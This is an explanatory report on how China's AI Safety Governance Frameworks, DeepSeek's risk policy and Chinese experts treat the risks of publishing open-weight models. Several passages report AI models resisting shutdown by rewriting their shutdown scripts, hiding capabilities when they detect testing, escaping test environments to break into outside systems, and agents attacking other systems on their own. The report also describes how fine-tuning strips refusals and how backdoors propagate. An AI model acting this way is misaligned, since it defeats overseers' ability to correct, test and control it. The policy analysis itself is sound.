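# Open-source AI risk in Chinese safety frameworks and expert debate

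## What does publishing a model's weights change, and who makes China's AI safety rules?

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest AI models that anyone can download. Chinese official bodies, laboratories and scholars are increasingly writing about the dangers of doing so. They warn that strangers can use a published model for cyberattacks or weapons work, and that its developer cannot take it back. In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source and for better measures against loss of control over AI. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) sees an unresolved tension between openness and security, because officials want both and have not yet decided how to balance them. Whether they limit releases depends partly on how publication changes a model's risks, and partly on which Chinese bodies can act and how much force their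 documents carry.

### From hosted service to download

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and offer the model as a hosted service. People then use it through a website or app, or connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API), and every request passes through machines the developer controls. If the developer instead publishes the weights, anyone who downloads the files, which are large, can run the model on their own hardware or a rented server, alter it and pass it on without the developer knowing.

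Models can be open to different degrees. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review written with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, describes a scale from models that outsiders cannot access, through chat apps and APIs, to releases that include the weights, training data and code. Chinese documents usually call any downloadable model "open source" (开源), but the standard definition of the term also requires information about the training data. Analysts for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the required information. "Open-weight" is the accurate name for such models. Outsiders can test how they behave but cannot fully trace how they came to behave that way.

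The main Chinese developers of open-weight models are Alibaba (with its Qwen series), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM). *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), presented to Harvard students in October, includes a timeline of key open-weight releases in which all four entries for 2026 come from Z.ai or Moonshot. These models trail the best closed ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models take to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

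### What the developer gives up

Companies that host a model add guardrails that filter its inputs and outputs and monitor for abuse. These guardrails are separate programs, so publishing the weights does not publish them. A developer can release its filters alongside the model, but anyone running the model can trivially switch them off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). DeepSeek takes this into account in the risk policy it published in December 2026. Before publishing any model, the company will test it without the service's guardrails, according to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

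Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the effects of this training remain in the weights when they are published. But anyone who has the weights can remove these refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, reports that a small number of harmful examples is enough. An attacker can prompt the model to write these examples instead of collecting them. Researchers have also broken leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets can weaken refusals too, so a company that adapts a model for its own business may make it less safe without noticing.

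The largest models take substantial computing power and skill to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues see the misuse risk at the frontier as coming mainly from well-resourced actors. Webster puts the cost of hardware for running the most capable models at full capacity at millions of dollars. These requirements offer less protection than they seem to, because the retraining has to happen only once. A skilled team can remove a model's refusals and republish it for people who couldn't have done the work themselves. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

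The most durable defence is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for an attacker to recover. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. However, a user can still give the model the missing information at run time, and results vary by subject. In some studies, filtering markedly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, since attackers and defenders use much the same skills.

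Releasing the weights also prevents the developer from seeing how people use the model. A company that hosts a model can check customers' identities, spot runs of suspicious requests, close accounts and watermark the model's output. A developer can do none of this for a copy that someone else runs, and has little chance of tracing a copy used in a crime. It has to rely on indirect evidence, such as modified versions on public download sites or patterns of abuse on comparable hosted services.

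Finally, nobody can recall the copies. Casper and colleagues compare two releases by the American developer OpenAI. After its April 2025 update of the hosted model GPT-4o, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month. Download platforms can remove a listing, which stops many casual users but doesn't affect existing copies. Developers can't force repairs either, because each company that has built on the weights decides for itself whether to install a corrected version. Developers can delay publication but not reverse it, so they have to decide on the evidence available beforehand. That evidence is getting harder to trust because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according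 to Bengio and colleagues.

### The case for release

Supporters of open weights see the absence of a gatekeeper as a benefit. Researchers outside the company can check its claims, and some kinds of safety research, such as studying a model's internal workings, need direct access to the weights. DeepSeek's R1, published in January 2025, gave independent researchers a model close to the frontier to examine. An organisation with sensitive records can run a model on its own machines without sending data to a third party. Security teams can adapt one to look for flaws in their own networks without depending on a few closed providers. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Few institutions can pay that, but many can adapt a published model to a minority language or to medical note-taking.

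China has its own reasons to publish model weights. Webster lists the spread of Chinese technology into workflows around the world, the goodwill that may come with it, and the attention that helps start-ups attract investors and staff. Scarce chips are another reason. Chinese companies struggle to serve all their users while training the next model, and people who download a model run it on their own hardware.

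How the two sides balance depends on what analysts call a release's marginal risk, the danger it adds compared with models and tools people can already get. Publishing a model that only matches what is cheaply available adds little risk. The test is sensible, but total risk can grow even if every release passes, because each release raises the baseline for the next and small increases accumulate. According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations still don't assess marginal risk systematically.

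Experience so far does not settle the matter. Nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy essay, cautions against treating that as evidence of safety. Serious harm on a smaller scale is well documented. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of releasing weights may outweigh the added risk when models are too weak to be dangerous. The dispute is therefore mostly about the strongest models, and it intensifies as open models approach the frontier.

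### Misuse and loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down an AI system. Unlike misuse, it does not require a person who wants to do harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, the system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. DeepSeek's policy similarly distinguishes between a model that can deceive and one that is inclined to.

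Publishing a model's weights directly increases the risk of misuse, because the developer can no longer filter or monitor how the model is used, and users can remove its refusals. The effect on loss of control is less clear, since a model with bad tendencies has them even when it runs only on its developer's servers. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse because they see no substantial evidence that it belongs there.

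One recent test by Concordia AI, the organisation behind that guide, provides some evidence to the contrary. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script at a rate of 40% without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. The test covered one model in a staged setting and does not show that published models escape control, but the guardrails did suppress the behaviour, and a downloaded model lacks them. Release also affects the third condition, because strangers then decide which systems and permissions a model receives. The reasonable reading is that release could worsen loss of control without being its main source. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar division. Its priorities for open weights include testing a model after deliberate harmful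 retraining and tracing dangerous copies, while those for loss of control include checking the AI systems that developers use to supervise other AI.

Chinese official usage does not always distinguish loss of control from misuse. Webster notes that "control" in Xi's speech means more than preventing an AI system from going rogue. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes, in English, a warning in China's 2025 safety framework about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. That warning is about misuse, since the worry is that terrorists might obtain the knowledge.

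### Who makes the rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. It issues binding rules, often jointly with ministries, and runs the filing procedure that public generative AI services go through before launch. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes technical standards. The lawyer Mark (2024), in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, describes TC260 as part of the Standardization Administration of China. That is its formal position, but the CAC guides its work on AI, and Sheehan and Singer place it under the CAC. TC260 published AI Safety Governance Frameworks in September of 2024, 2025 and 2026.

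CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, released the 2025 edition with TC260. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology centre of the CAC among the drafters of the 2026 edition. It does not list CNCERT, but the list is open-ended.

Since 16 October 2026, companies have had to register listed technologies with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting them, a duty separate from filing a service with the CAC. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, makes no rules. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represents China abroad and advises the government, while some of its members, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, do the testing.

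The documents these bodies produce differ greatly in force. From strongest to weakest:

| Instrument | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding, and prevails over everything below | Cybersecurity Law |
| Departmental rule | The CAC or a ministry, often several together | Binding within the issuer's field | The 2023 interim measures on generative AI services |
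| National standard | The standards authorities; TC260 prepares those on cybersecurity | Binding if mandatory; otherwise voluntary unless a rule or contract requires it | Labelling of AI-generated content |
| Non-binding framework | TC260 | Guidance only | The AI Safety Governance Frameworks |
| Company policy | The company | Self-imposed | DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 |

Regulations issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, rank below laws and above departmental rules. By contrast, DeepSeek calls its policy on systemic AI risk an internal framework, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026).

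Ideas can move quickly from a Framework into standards. Four months after the first Framework, TC260 circulated a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect. Ten days after the second Framework, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding requirements much faster than the United States does. A passage on open-source models in a Framework may therefore preview a binding rule, even though the Framework itself is not binding. Not every concern becomes a binding rule, however. The desire to control politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules so far, and Sheehan and Singer doubt that this priority will change.

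Translation can hide which concern a document is about. Mandarin generally uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Mark's English title for the 2024 document uses "Security", while Sheehan and Singer use "Safety" for its successor. Wang (2025), in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, reproduced the industry commitments in both languages, and the Chinese version uses the single word where the English has "security and safety". A Chinese text on AI *anquan* may deal with hacking, forbidden political content or machines that resist shutdown, so readers have to check which risks it lists.

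## What do the 2024 and 2025 AI Safety Governance Frameworks say about open-source models?

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), or Framework 1.0, mentions open source only once, when it recommends making AI technology available on open-source terms. Framework 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, also warns that flaws in an open base model can spread to everything others build on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious models of their own. The only technical countermeasure it proposes is to assess more thoroughly how flaws spread.

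### How the Frameworks pair risks with countermeasures

Both editions set out principles of governance, then a list of risks, technical countermeasures, wider governance measures and safety guidelines. Each came with an official English translation. In version 1.0, TC260 sorted 26 risks into two classes. Thirteen are inherent in the technology and concern models, data and the systems that support them. The other thirteen arise from how people use AI, and include cyberattacks and discrimination.

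A table at the end of Framework 1.0 links each risk to technical countermeasures and governance measures. For badly labelled training data, for example, the technical countermeasure is to use accurate and diverse data and filter out errors, and the governance measure is better regulation of data security and personal information. The governance measures for the thirteen risks that arise from use are much less specific. The same five broad measures, including training more safety specialists and promoting international exchange, cover all thirteen, so any response specific to one of these risks has to be a technical countermeasure.

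Sheehan and Singer describe the same pairing as the core of Framework 2.0, which covers nearly thirty risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a briefing from a project that posts a European standards expert to China, says the new edition adds a class of "derivative" risks. These affect society at large, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says Framework 1.0 also had this third class, but the 2024 text has only two.

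### Open source as a remedy in 2024

Version 1.0 mentions open source only once, in a governance measure on supply chains. TC260 recommends sharing knowledge, releasing AI technologies under open-source terms and jointly developing chips, frameworks and software. The measure addresses the risk that "certain countries" will use export restrictions and technology barriers to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. In 2024, TC260 presented open source as a way to depend less on foreign suppliers and did not list any danger in publishing a model.

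Other passages apply to open models without mentioning them. In the most relevant one, TC260 observes that companies commonly build AI applications by fine-tuning or re-engineering a foundation model (a general model that others adapt), and that security flaws in the foundation model then pass to the models built on it. The table lists two countermeasures for this risk: protecting a model from interference and tampering while it runs, and making sure that its outputs comply with the law when they contain sensitive personal information or important data. Neither would find a flaw that was already in the weights when a company downloaded them, so a company could follow both and still pass the flaw on to its customers.

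TC260 also warns that the software libraries, toolkits and interfaces developers use to design, train and run models may contain weaknesses, including backdoors planted deliberately for an attacker to trigger later. Its countermeasures are to disclose how AI systems work and what risks they carry, and to improve security on platforms that bring many models together. The second measure could apply to websites that host models for download, although TC260 does not mention them. TC260 also gives a more practical instruction, to track software and hardware flaws and repair them promptly, but the table lists it as a response to supply disruptions.

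Under the 2024 guidelines, service providers should review the responsibility statements that developers supply, so that responsibility can be traced back through any reused models, including open ones. This assumes that developers write such statements, but writing one is not among the ten guidelines for developers. The nearest instruction is to assess how well a product withstands outside interference and then tell service providers and users what it is for, what precautions to take and which uses to avoid. A developer could publish this notice with a model's weights but could not make sure that the people who downloaded them had read it.

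Much of the other advice assumes that the developer or provider keeps control of the model. TC260 treats the theft of a model's parameters, which include its weights, as a risk to intellectual property and business secrets, but a company that publishes its weights gives up that secrecy on purpose. TC260 also says that developers should be able to roll back a commercial version and that service providers should reserve the right to end a service when they detect misuse. Neither measure affects downloaded copies. Anyone providing models abroad should comply with export controls, according to TC260, which doesn't say whether a public download counts.

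### What the drafters added in 2025

Framework 2.0 cites open models as one of the reasons for revising the document after only a year. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the preface describes recent breakthroughs as "beyond expectation" and gives two examples: powerful reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and the open-sourcing of small, efficient models, which has made AI systems much easier to deploy. The preface presents open-sourcing as a change in technology, and its dangers appear in the list of risks.

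The governance measures changed too. Geopolitechs lists "open-source and supply chain security" among them, along with ethical reviews and shared risk databases. Version 1.0 presented open source as part of the solution to an insecure supply chain, while 2.0 also addresses the security of open source itself.

The new edition also makes it harder to tell who should act. In 1.0, TC260 wrote separate guidelines for developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. According to SESEC, 2.0 replaces these with guidelines for each stage of an AI system's life. Geopolitechs lists the stages as research and development, deployment, operation and use, with more than 30 measures across them. A company that both builds a model and runs the service can work through the whole list. With an open model, the developer's part may end after the first stage, and strangers carry out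 the rest. The framework has no separate stage for publishing the weights, which happens between development and deployment.

| Risk | Edition | Countermeasure | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws pass from a foundation model to models built on it | 1.0 | Protect running models from tampering; control sensitive data in outputs | Developers, service providers and users |
| | 1.0 | Review developers' responsibility statements | Service providers |
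| | 2.0 | Strengthen assessment of how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models | Not specified |
| Criminals train malicious models from open ones | 1.0 | Risk not listed | – |
| | 2.0 | None of its own | – |
| Third-party tools contain flaws or backdoors | 1.0 | Disclose how systems work; improve security on platforms that bring many models together | Developers, service providers and users |
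| | 2.0 | Check the tools for vulnerabilities | Whoever deploys the system |
| The supply chain is insecure | 1.0 | Track and repair flaws in components | Developers, service providers and users |
| | 1.0 | Release technology under open-source terms | Government and industry |
| | 2.0 | Improve open-source and supply-chain security | Government and industry |

### Flaws that spread from a base model

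Sheehan and Singer describe the drafters' concern as the "propagation and amplification" of defects. A flaw spreads because companies build on one another's models, and it grows more serious because so many products share the same base. Suppose a developer publishes a base model with a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase. A software company fine-tunes the model on customer-service records and sells the result to banks and airlines. If the backdoor survives the fine-tuning, an attacker who learns the phrase can use it against all of those customers.

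TC260's 2024 framework had already described how flaws spread. The 2025 framework adds that open-source models can carry them, and it calls for stronger "assessment of security flaws propagation from foundation models and open-source models". This countermeasure at least addresses the spread of flaws, which makes it an improvement on the earlier advice to guard running models against tampering.

Sheehan and Singer are nevertheless understandably unsatisfied with the drafters' answer to open-source risks. The sentence doesn't specify who should carry out the assessment, whether it should happen before or after publication, or what should follow if it finds a serious flaw. Specifying who is responsible is especially important with open weights, because the developer and the deployer could each reasonably expect the other to do the assessment. The developer knows what went into the training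 data but cannot see what other companies build, while a deployer knows its own product but usually cannot inspect the training data.

### Criminals who train their own models

The framework also warns that open-source foundation models will make it "easier for criminals ..." Few criminals could afford to train a capable model from scratch, but they can fine-tune an open one on material such as fraudulent messages or malicious code.

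TC260's Framework 1.0 lists many crimes that AI could assist, including phishing, password cracking and writing malicious code, but its countermeasures address people who misuse someone else's system. It recommends that providers restrict a service to its intended purpose, remove features open to abuse and improve their ability to trace how customers use it. These measures don't affect someone who has trained a private model on their own machine. Only steps taken before a model is published could do so, such as filtering the training data or withholding the weights.

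The framework proposes none of these steps specifically for malicious models. Its only countermeasure on open source is to assess the spread of security flaws, which is a different problem. A model with no security flaws can still be useful to criminals, and a reliable model would probably suit them better than a defective one.

Some other measures in 2.0 would still help after a model is published. Jiang reports that 2.0 recommends using deepfake detection tools when government bodies publish information and when courts collect evidence. Those who receive a fake can use these tools without the model developer's cooperation. However, the tools only help against forgeries and would do little against a model trained to find weaknesses in computer networks.

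Chinese researchers were already working on more direct defences. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes two papers from the months around the release of 2.0. A team at South China University of Technology trained models to answer harmful requests with irrelevant but harmless text, such as instructions for making coffee in reply to a question about bombs. If an attacker then fine-tunes such a model for harmful purposes, it loses much of its general ability to follow instructions. Researchers at Peking and Tsinghua universities tried to erase dangerous knowledge by changing a model's internal representations in a way that retraining could not reverse. Both teams report that their methods outperform the alternatives. Attackers have undone other ways of making models forget with very little fine-tuning, so regulators would want independent teams to try to break these methods before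 relying on them. But the drafters could have asked developers to test how a model behaves after deliberate harmful retraining, which would have been more concrete than asking for stronger assessment.

Sheehan and Singer call Framework 2.0 the Chinese government's first authoritative discussion of the risks of open weights. The 2024 text supports this claim, since its only reference to open source is favourable. The claim is strongest for the malicious-model warning, which has no equivalent in 1.0, whereas the warning about spreading flaws builds on what TC260 had written a year earlier. Neither edition is binding, so "authoritative" refers to who was behind the document. Sheehan and Singer still consider the acknowledgement significant because the government had generally supported open-source models.

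### Does the grading scheme cover the release of a model?

DLA Piper's *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), a law firm's summary, points out that 1.0 only sorts risks by type, whereas the European Union's AI Act divides AI systems into four levels of risk and sets requirements for each. TC260 did recommend that China develop a way to grade AI systems. It also proposed registering systems used in particular industries and those whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold, though it did not suggest a figure. The threshold could apply to a powerful open model before anyone had put it to use, because it depends on what the system can do.

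Framework 2.0 introduces a scale with five risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on how intelligent the system is, what it is used for, and how widely people use it.

Suppose a bookshop downloads an open model and runs it on one computer to draft descriptions of its stock, which the owner reads before posting. An electricity company downloads the same model and connects it to the software that manages supply across several provinces. The level of intelligence is the same in both cases, but the electricity company's use is far more sensitive, and a mistake could affect millions of people. The bookshop's use would fall near the bottom of the scale and the electricity company's near the top. The exact levels would depend on how regulators in each sector adapt the scheme, which Sheehan and Singer describe as "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic".

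When a developer uploads a model's weights, the model's intelligence can be assessed, but the other two factors, application and scale, are missing because nobody is using it yet. The developer could try to forecast them. If it assumed the worst possible use, almost every capable model would receive a very high grade. If it assumed the most common uses, it would overlook the few people who want the model for crime. Scale is a particularly poor guide to that danger, because a single gang with one copy may still do great damage.

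The follow-up work suggests that the drafters had applications in mind rather than model releases. According to SESEC, the standard that TC260 began preparing is titled "Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application". The drafters also expected sector regulators to apply the scheme. A health regulator can grade a hospital's diagnostic system, including one built on an open model, but a general-purpose model released for download doesn't belong to any one sector. The 2025 scheme therefore grades what deployers do with a model, not the developer's decision to publish it.

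### Weapons knowledge and loss of control

Publishing weights might matter most for the most severe risks in the Frameworks. In version 1.0, TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The table pairs this risk with limits on services and better tracing of how people use AI systems, both of which require a provider who controls the model. TC260 also told developers to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of their training sets. That protection would remain after the weights are published, but the table lists it as a response to poisoned, improper or leaked data, not to the weapons risk.

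The 2025 edition explains in more detail how an attacker could get the knowledge. According to Jiang, its reasoning is that developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include the basic science behind these weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and gives them to the model as it answers. Without effective governance, extremists or terrorists could use such systems to gain know-how and even to make and use weapons. Sheehan and Singer describe excluding sensitive training data as one of the drafters' countermeasures to this risk. It fits the risk better than the countermeasure in the 2024 table.

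This passage does not mention open weights. Readers can easily infer the connection, since anyone who downloads a model can attach it to any collection of documents without a provider noticing. The warning about malicious models refers to criminals in general and does not mention weapons.

The Frameworks use "loss of control" for more than this weapons risk. In a passage on finance, energy, traffic and medicine, 1.0 uses the phrase for systems that malfunction after improper use or an outside attack. It also describes a more dramatic risk, that AI becomes "uncontrollable in the future". Such AI could acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. Version 2.0 keeps almost the same list and adds that intelligence might increase in sudden, unexpected leaps.

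The response to this risk became more specific in 2.0. The table in 1.0 offers only emergency management and control measures for AI in key sectors. According to Sheehan and Singer, 2.0 suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Its new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI puts human control first and says people should keep the final decision at critical stages.

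Again, the framework does not connect the danger to open weights, and its countermeasures depend on someone responsible having access to the running system. A hospital that runs an open model on its own servers can install an emergency switch, but the model's developer has no such switch. Stopping a dangerous model would therefore require every deployer to act, including those who deliberately removed its safeguards.

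### How Chinese experts explained the 2025 edition

The CAC published a commentary by Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, on Framework 2.0. According to Jiang, Wang sees a "major leap" in the logic of governance because the central aim is now to keep technology under human control, not just to prevent risks. Wang highlights a new principle that combines trustworthy use with preventing loss of control. He also welcomes the section on derivative risks, which extends AI safety beyond harmful content to social structure, scientific practice and humanity's long-term survival.

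Hong Yanqing, who teaches cybersecurity at the Beijing Institute of Technology, similarly explains the new principle as protection against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. Sheehan and Singer quote his view that the update brought "existential risks" into policy, which he says include both AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour and people who use AI to build weapons of mass destruction. Hong also stresses that China's approach fits with international practice. For example, he compares its labelling and tracing of AI-generated content with American and European rules.

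Sheehan and Singer put open-source models first among the three main changes in 2.0, ahead of social effects and catastrophic risks. In their account of Hong's commentary and in Jiang's article, the two Chinese experts, Hong and Wang, concentrate on extreme risks and human control, and open models are not a main theme. This does not mean they were unconcerned about open models, since Hong's worry about weapons applies to those models as much as to any others. But the official explanation of the document did not present it primarily as a response to open weights.

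Sheehan and Singer conclude that the Framework is aimed mainly at a domestic audience. That makes it more likely that its warnings about open models reflect real official concern and could lead to standards. The CAC released 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, where China promoted a different initiative. The first edition had also led to Chinese standards within months. Sheehan and Singer also consider the possibility that the Framework is mainly diplomacy. In support of that reading, the drafters say that the first edition was meant to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and they call for countries to share information about threats.

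The first practical document to follow, a guide to AI emergencies, did not take up those warnings. TC260 published it on 22 September 2025, a week after the release of 2.0. According to Concordia AI, the guide is for service providers, covers harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and sorts incidents into four levels of severity. The most serious level includes large-scale misinformation that threatens national security. The guide briefly mentions AI that shares hacking techniques, but it does not cover other dangerous misuse or loss of control. Its measures for containing an incident, such as suspending the service and retraining the model, would not affect downloaded copies.

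## What did the 2026 framework add on open-source models?

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. It now acknowledges that people can remove an open-source model's safety mechanisms and that nobody can update or repair every copy. It also lists different weaknesses for closed models. A state television interviewer said that the framework also draws red lines for downloading and using open models, but neither the interviewer nor the scholar who answered gave an example of forbidden conduct.

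### Safeguards that users can remove

The acknowledgement comes early in the list of risks, under the heading "unreliable safety mechanisms" (安全机制不可靠). TC260 first says that any model can fail to absorb safety rules properly if its training does too little to align it with them. With closed models, the company designs the safety mechanisms alone, so the rules are opaque, outsiders can hardly audit them and users cannot adjust them. These mechanisms also distinguish poorly between situations. With open-source models, people may remove, weaken or bypass the mechanisms (解除、削弱或绕过), and global updates or repairs (全局更新修复) are impossible.

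The 2025 framework warned that flaws spread from open base models and that criminals could train malicious versions. The new passage is about safeguards, and it applies more widely, because "weaken" could cover a company that fine-tunes a model on its customer records and accidentally loses some of the refusals. The point about repair also shows a limit of the 2025 countermeasure, which was to assess how flaws spread. An assessor who traces a flaw to fifty products cannot make the companies behind them fix it, and may not find every affected product.

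TC260 places the passage under risks inherent in the technology, alongside hallucination (models making things up), rather than under risks that arise from use. On this view, an open model's safeguards are removable whether or not anyone misuses the model. That makes it a little harder for a developer to argue that whoever tampered with the model is solely at fault.

The 2026 framework does not say whether open or closed models are safer. It faults closed models partly because outsiders can't audit them and users can't adapt them, and publishing the weights helps with both problems. Officials could cite the framework's opening principles either to restrict the release of a very dangerous model or to leave developers alone. The principles make innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and promise new technologies some room for error, but they also call for prompt action against risks to national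 security and human survival, and for work on shared norms to deal with catastrophic AI risks.

The same part of the framework describes other risks that are also worse for open models, although it does not make that comparison. It warns that an attacker may tamper with a model's weights or plant a backdoor. Anyone can download an open model's weights, alter them and upload the result as an improved version, while an attacker targeting a closed model first has to break into the company's systems. The framework also warns that personal information from the training data can remain in a model's parameters and leak later. A provider can filter such leaks from a hosted model but not from downloaded copies.

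### Agents, automated attacks and self-improving AI

The preface to Framework 2.0 gives the open-sourcing of small, efficient models as one reason for a new edition. The preface to Framework 3.0 does not mention open source. It describes how AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and how cyberattacks are becoming automated, larger and more intelligent. It also reports signs that models have begun to improve themselves, and says people should watch whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

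The 2026 framework adds a risk category for agents, which are AI systems that plan tasks and use tools to complete them. It lists stolen or excessive permissions, planning mistakes, poisoned tools and corrupted memory. A separate appendix on managing agent risks takes up about nine pages in Chinese, as many as all four sets of safety guidelines together.

In 2024, TC260 described uncontrollable AI as a future danger, but in 3.0 it cites reported cases. Some models that were told to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and continued the task. Some detected that they were being tested and hid what they could do. Others exploited flaws in a test environment to escape it and broke into real systems outside to improve their scores.

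The cybersecurity section describes three dangers. First, AI lets unskilled attackers launch complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and lets them build and spread weapons that attack autonomously. Second, defences that rely on fixed rules and known samples may fail against attacks that adapt, and countries or organisations with weaker AI will fall behind. Third, an agent may decide by itself to attack another system to achieve a legitimate goal.

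TC260 does not connect these dangers to open models, but the connection follows from its reasoning. In a box on autonomous attacks, TC260 says that an agent's faulty reasoning can lead directly to real operations when three protections are inadequate: limits on the model's behaviour, isolation in a closed environment, and real-time monitoring. According to its own account of open models, anyone who has the weights can remove the limits on behaviour. Isolation and monitoring depend on whoever runs the agent, so a careful hospital may do both well, but a criminal has no reason to do either.

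Open release is most clearly linked to deliberate attacks, since no provider monitors a model running on a private machine. It is less closely linked to attacks that an agent starts on its own, since a hosted model can start them too. For these, release mainly increases the number of places where agents run without good supervision.

The link is more speculative for self-improving AI. Few people who download a frontier model have the computing power to run it in a loop that trains a better one. But a developer has to judge a model's dangers before publishing it, and better agent software can later get more out of the same weights. Faster progress therefore makes that judgement less reliable.

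Officials had shown how they might respond to agents before Framework 3.0 appeared. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a surge of attention to the safety of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Several government agencies issued warnings, set up dedicated standards and carried out safety assessments aimed at cloud platforms where people deploy it. Cloud platforms are a practical target because regulators can find them and the platforms control the machines. The same approach could work for open-weight models run on rented servers, but not for those run on a user's own hardware.

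### Two meanings of supply-chain security

The 2026 framework has separate entries for two problems that people often call supply-chain security. One is whether an AI system's parts are trustworthy. TC260 lists development frameworks, software libraries and communication protocols, along with the skills, plug-ins and interfaces that agents call on. Any of these may contain flaws, backdoors or bad settings. An office could choose a sound open model and still leak its emails by installing a plug-in that secretly forwards them.

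The other problem is that the supply of components could be interrupted. The 2026 framework criticizes "certain countries" (个别国家) for using monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software, tools and services. The 2024 list did not include services. Downloaded weights offer some protection, since a model running on a Chinese company's own machines keeps working if a foreign provider closes the company's account. Open source therefore reduces the risk of interruption, but it adds to the first problem because it brings in components from many authors whom the user doesn't know.

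One response, described in China Policy's *institutionalising open source in*, is to fix the open-source ecosystem's security weaknesses by bringing more of it onshore to China and setting standards. China Policy counts seven of the world's top ten open-source models as Chinese, and it sees a conflict between Beijing's plans and the loosely governed, international collaboration that made this success possible. Domestic hosting would reduce the risk of a foreign cut-off, and checks at the point of download could catch some backdoors. Neither would make safeguards harder to remove, because users can alter a model from a Chinese website as easily as one from abroad.

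The checks are not yet in place. In CCTV News's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC data and technology centre that helped to draft the framework, said that China urgently needs routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. Companies that build on downloaded models particularly need the first two tests, since they can rarely do them themselves. Wang's candid remark suggests that China has issued advice on open-source security before developing adequate means to follow it.

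### What the drafters kept from 2025

Framework 3.0 keeps the basic structure of its predecessor. It classifies risks as inherent, application or derivative, and proposes technical responses and wider governance measures. The most important changes for open models are in the details.

| Subject | Framework 2.0 | Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Developments behind the new edition | Stronger reasoning models; open-sourcing of small, efficient models | Agents; automated cyberattack; self-improving AI |
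| New points about open models | Flaws spread from open base models; criminals can train malicious versions | Users can remove safeguards; nobody can repair every copy |
| Factors in grading a risk | Intelligence, use and scale | The same three |
| Safety guidelines | Four stages, none specifically for publishing weights | Four stages, none specifically for publishing weights |
| Open-source and supply-chain security | Listed as a governance measure | Kept; state television says the framework also covers downloading and use |

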